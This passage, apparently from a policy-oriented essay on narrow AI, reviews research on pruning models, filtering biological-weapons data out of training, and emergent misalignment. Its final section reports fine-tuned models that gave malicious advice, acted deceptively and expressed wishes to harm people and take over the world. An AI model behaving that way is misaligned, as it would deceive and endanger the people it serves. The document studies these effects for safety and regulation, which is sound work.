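Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons. They trained networks on two families of parity tasks and tried to keep one family while removing the other. Even after they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, some of the unwanted skill often remained. The amount depended on the network's random starting values. Results improved when they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty for every group of connections it used. This concentrated the wanted skill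 in fewer neurons, and pruning then removed the other skill completely.

Pruning also worked well for making networks smaller. In one experiment, the researchers took a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits and tried to reduce it to a small one that recognised only even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer neurons and fewer examples than training a small network from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The researchers got similar results when they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predict Python code.

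A smaller model is not necessarily narrower, however. In the Python experiment, after some further training, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting those least relevant to Python. If the model had stored its knowledge of Python separately, deleting the least relevant parts should have worked better. The researchers also did not test what else the pruned digit and language models could do, so those models may have kept unwanted abilities.

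Michaud and colleagues connect these problems to uncertainty about what general ability consists of. If a language model is a collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to copy out the ones they need. If its ability comes from a single general method of thinking, an equally strong narrow system might have to contain that method too, and would then be narrow only in what people had taught it or allowed it to do. The evidence so far does not settle which account is correct.

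A regulator would find it hard to certify that a system is narrow, because the certificate would have to cover what the system cannot do. It is easy to show that a pruned model writes good Python, but the regulator would also have to test whether it can still do chemistry, and run similar tests in every other field that someone might worry about.

### Leaving out a hazardous subject

A developer worried about one subject can keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the data for all but one.

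Their filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept those that contained fewer than two, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model then classified each remaining document as hazardous or not. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. These documents made up about 8% of the main training data and must have included a good deal of harmless biology.

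The standard test of such knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, which requires no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the options together. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects.

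The filtered models were also fairly resistant to relearning the removed material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot take them back or monitor how people use them.

Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions well. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences, though none of the defences they tested held against every attack they tried. The questions measured factual knowledge in small models, and a person would need much more than facts to make a weapon.

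A filtered model is still general by any current definition, since it can discuss law, cookery and programming, and anyone can redirect it to a new task with a sentence. It is less dangerous because one subject is missing. For someone worried about misuse, this may be better than narrowness, because it removes the hazard and keeps the benefits. Filtering does not help with a specialised biological model. ESM3's developers could leave out some data on dangerous viruses, but a protein model needs biology to be useful, just as the drug-design program needed information about toxicity.

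Filtering also does little to reduce the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, which is a superintelligent agent with harmful goals. Such an agent could learn the missing biology itself or find a plan that required no biology.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for one job is the usual way to make a specialised product. It does not confine the model to that job, as players of AI Dungeon discovered, and it can change the model's behaviour in areas the training did not cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues report an extreme case. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with code that contains security flaws. The users in the examples do not ask for the flaws, and the assistant does not mention them.

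The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that they also sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively when people asked them about other things. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of the time, expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. None of the training examples were about either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming, so it was not limited to general models.

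Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Both groups behaved normally, so insecure code alone cannot explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the original examples implied that the assistant was willing to harm the person it was helping, and the model applied this to everything else. *Follow the Gradient* describes later research that fits this explanation. The research found patterns of internal activity resembling a "misaligned persona", which predicted the bad behavior and helped cause it.

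Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. Rewarding a model for bad advice also produced it. Further training on only 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in one model trained on insecure code.

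The effect is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions reveal much more misalignment than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so developers might avoid some of the harm by stopping training sooner. On this evidence, a company that fine-tunes a model on accurate answers about car repair has little reason to expect it to become misaligned.

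The experiments are still evidence against treating a fine-tuned product as narrow for safety purposes. Unlike Deep Blue, a fine-tuned language model has abilities outside its intended task, and fine-tuning can change how it uses them. A tester who examined only the model's car-repair answers would find the bad advice about cars but miss changes in its behavior on other subjects.

Compute limits would not reveal the problem either, because this kind of fine-tuning takes very little computing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows misalignment after 40 training steps, far too few to trigger the EU's rule for modified models or the monitoring in the draft treaty. Aguirre's liability rules would at least give the company a reason to look for the problem, if the safe harbor for narrow systems did not cover a general model merely because its maker had trained it for one job.
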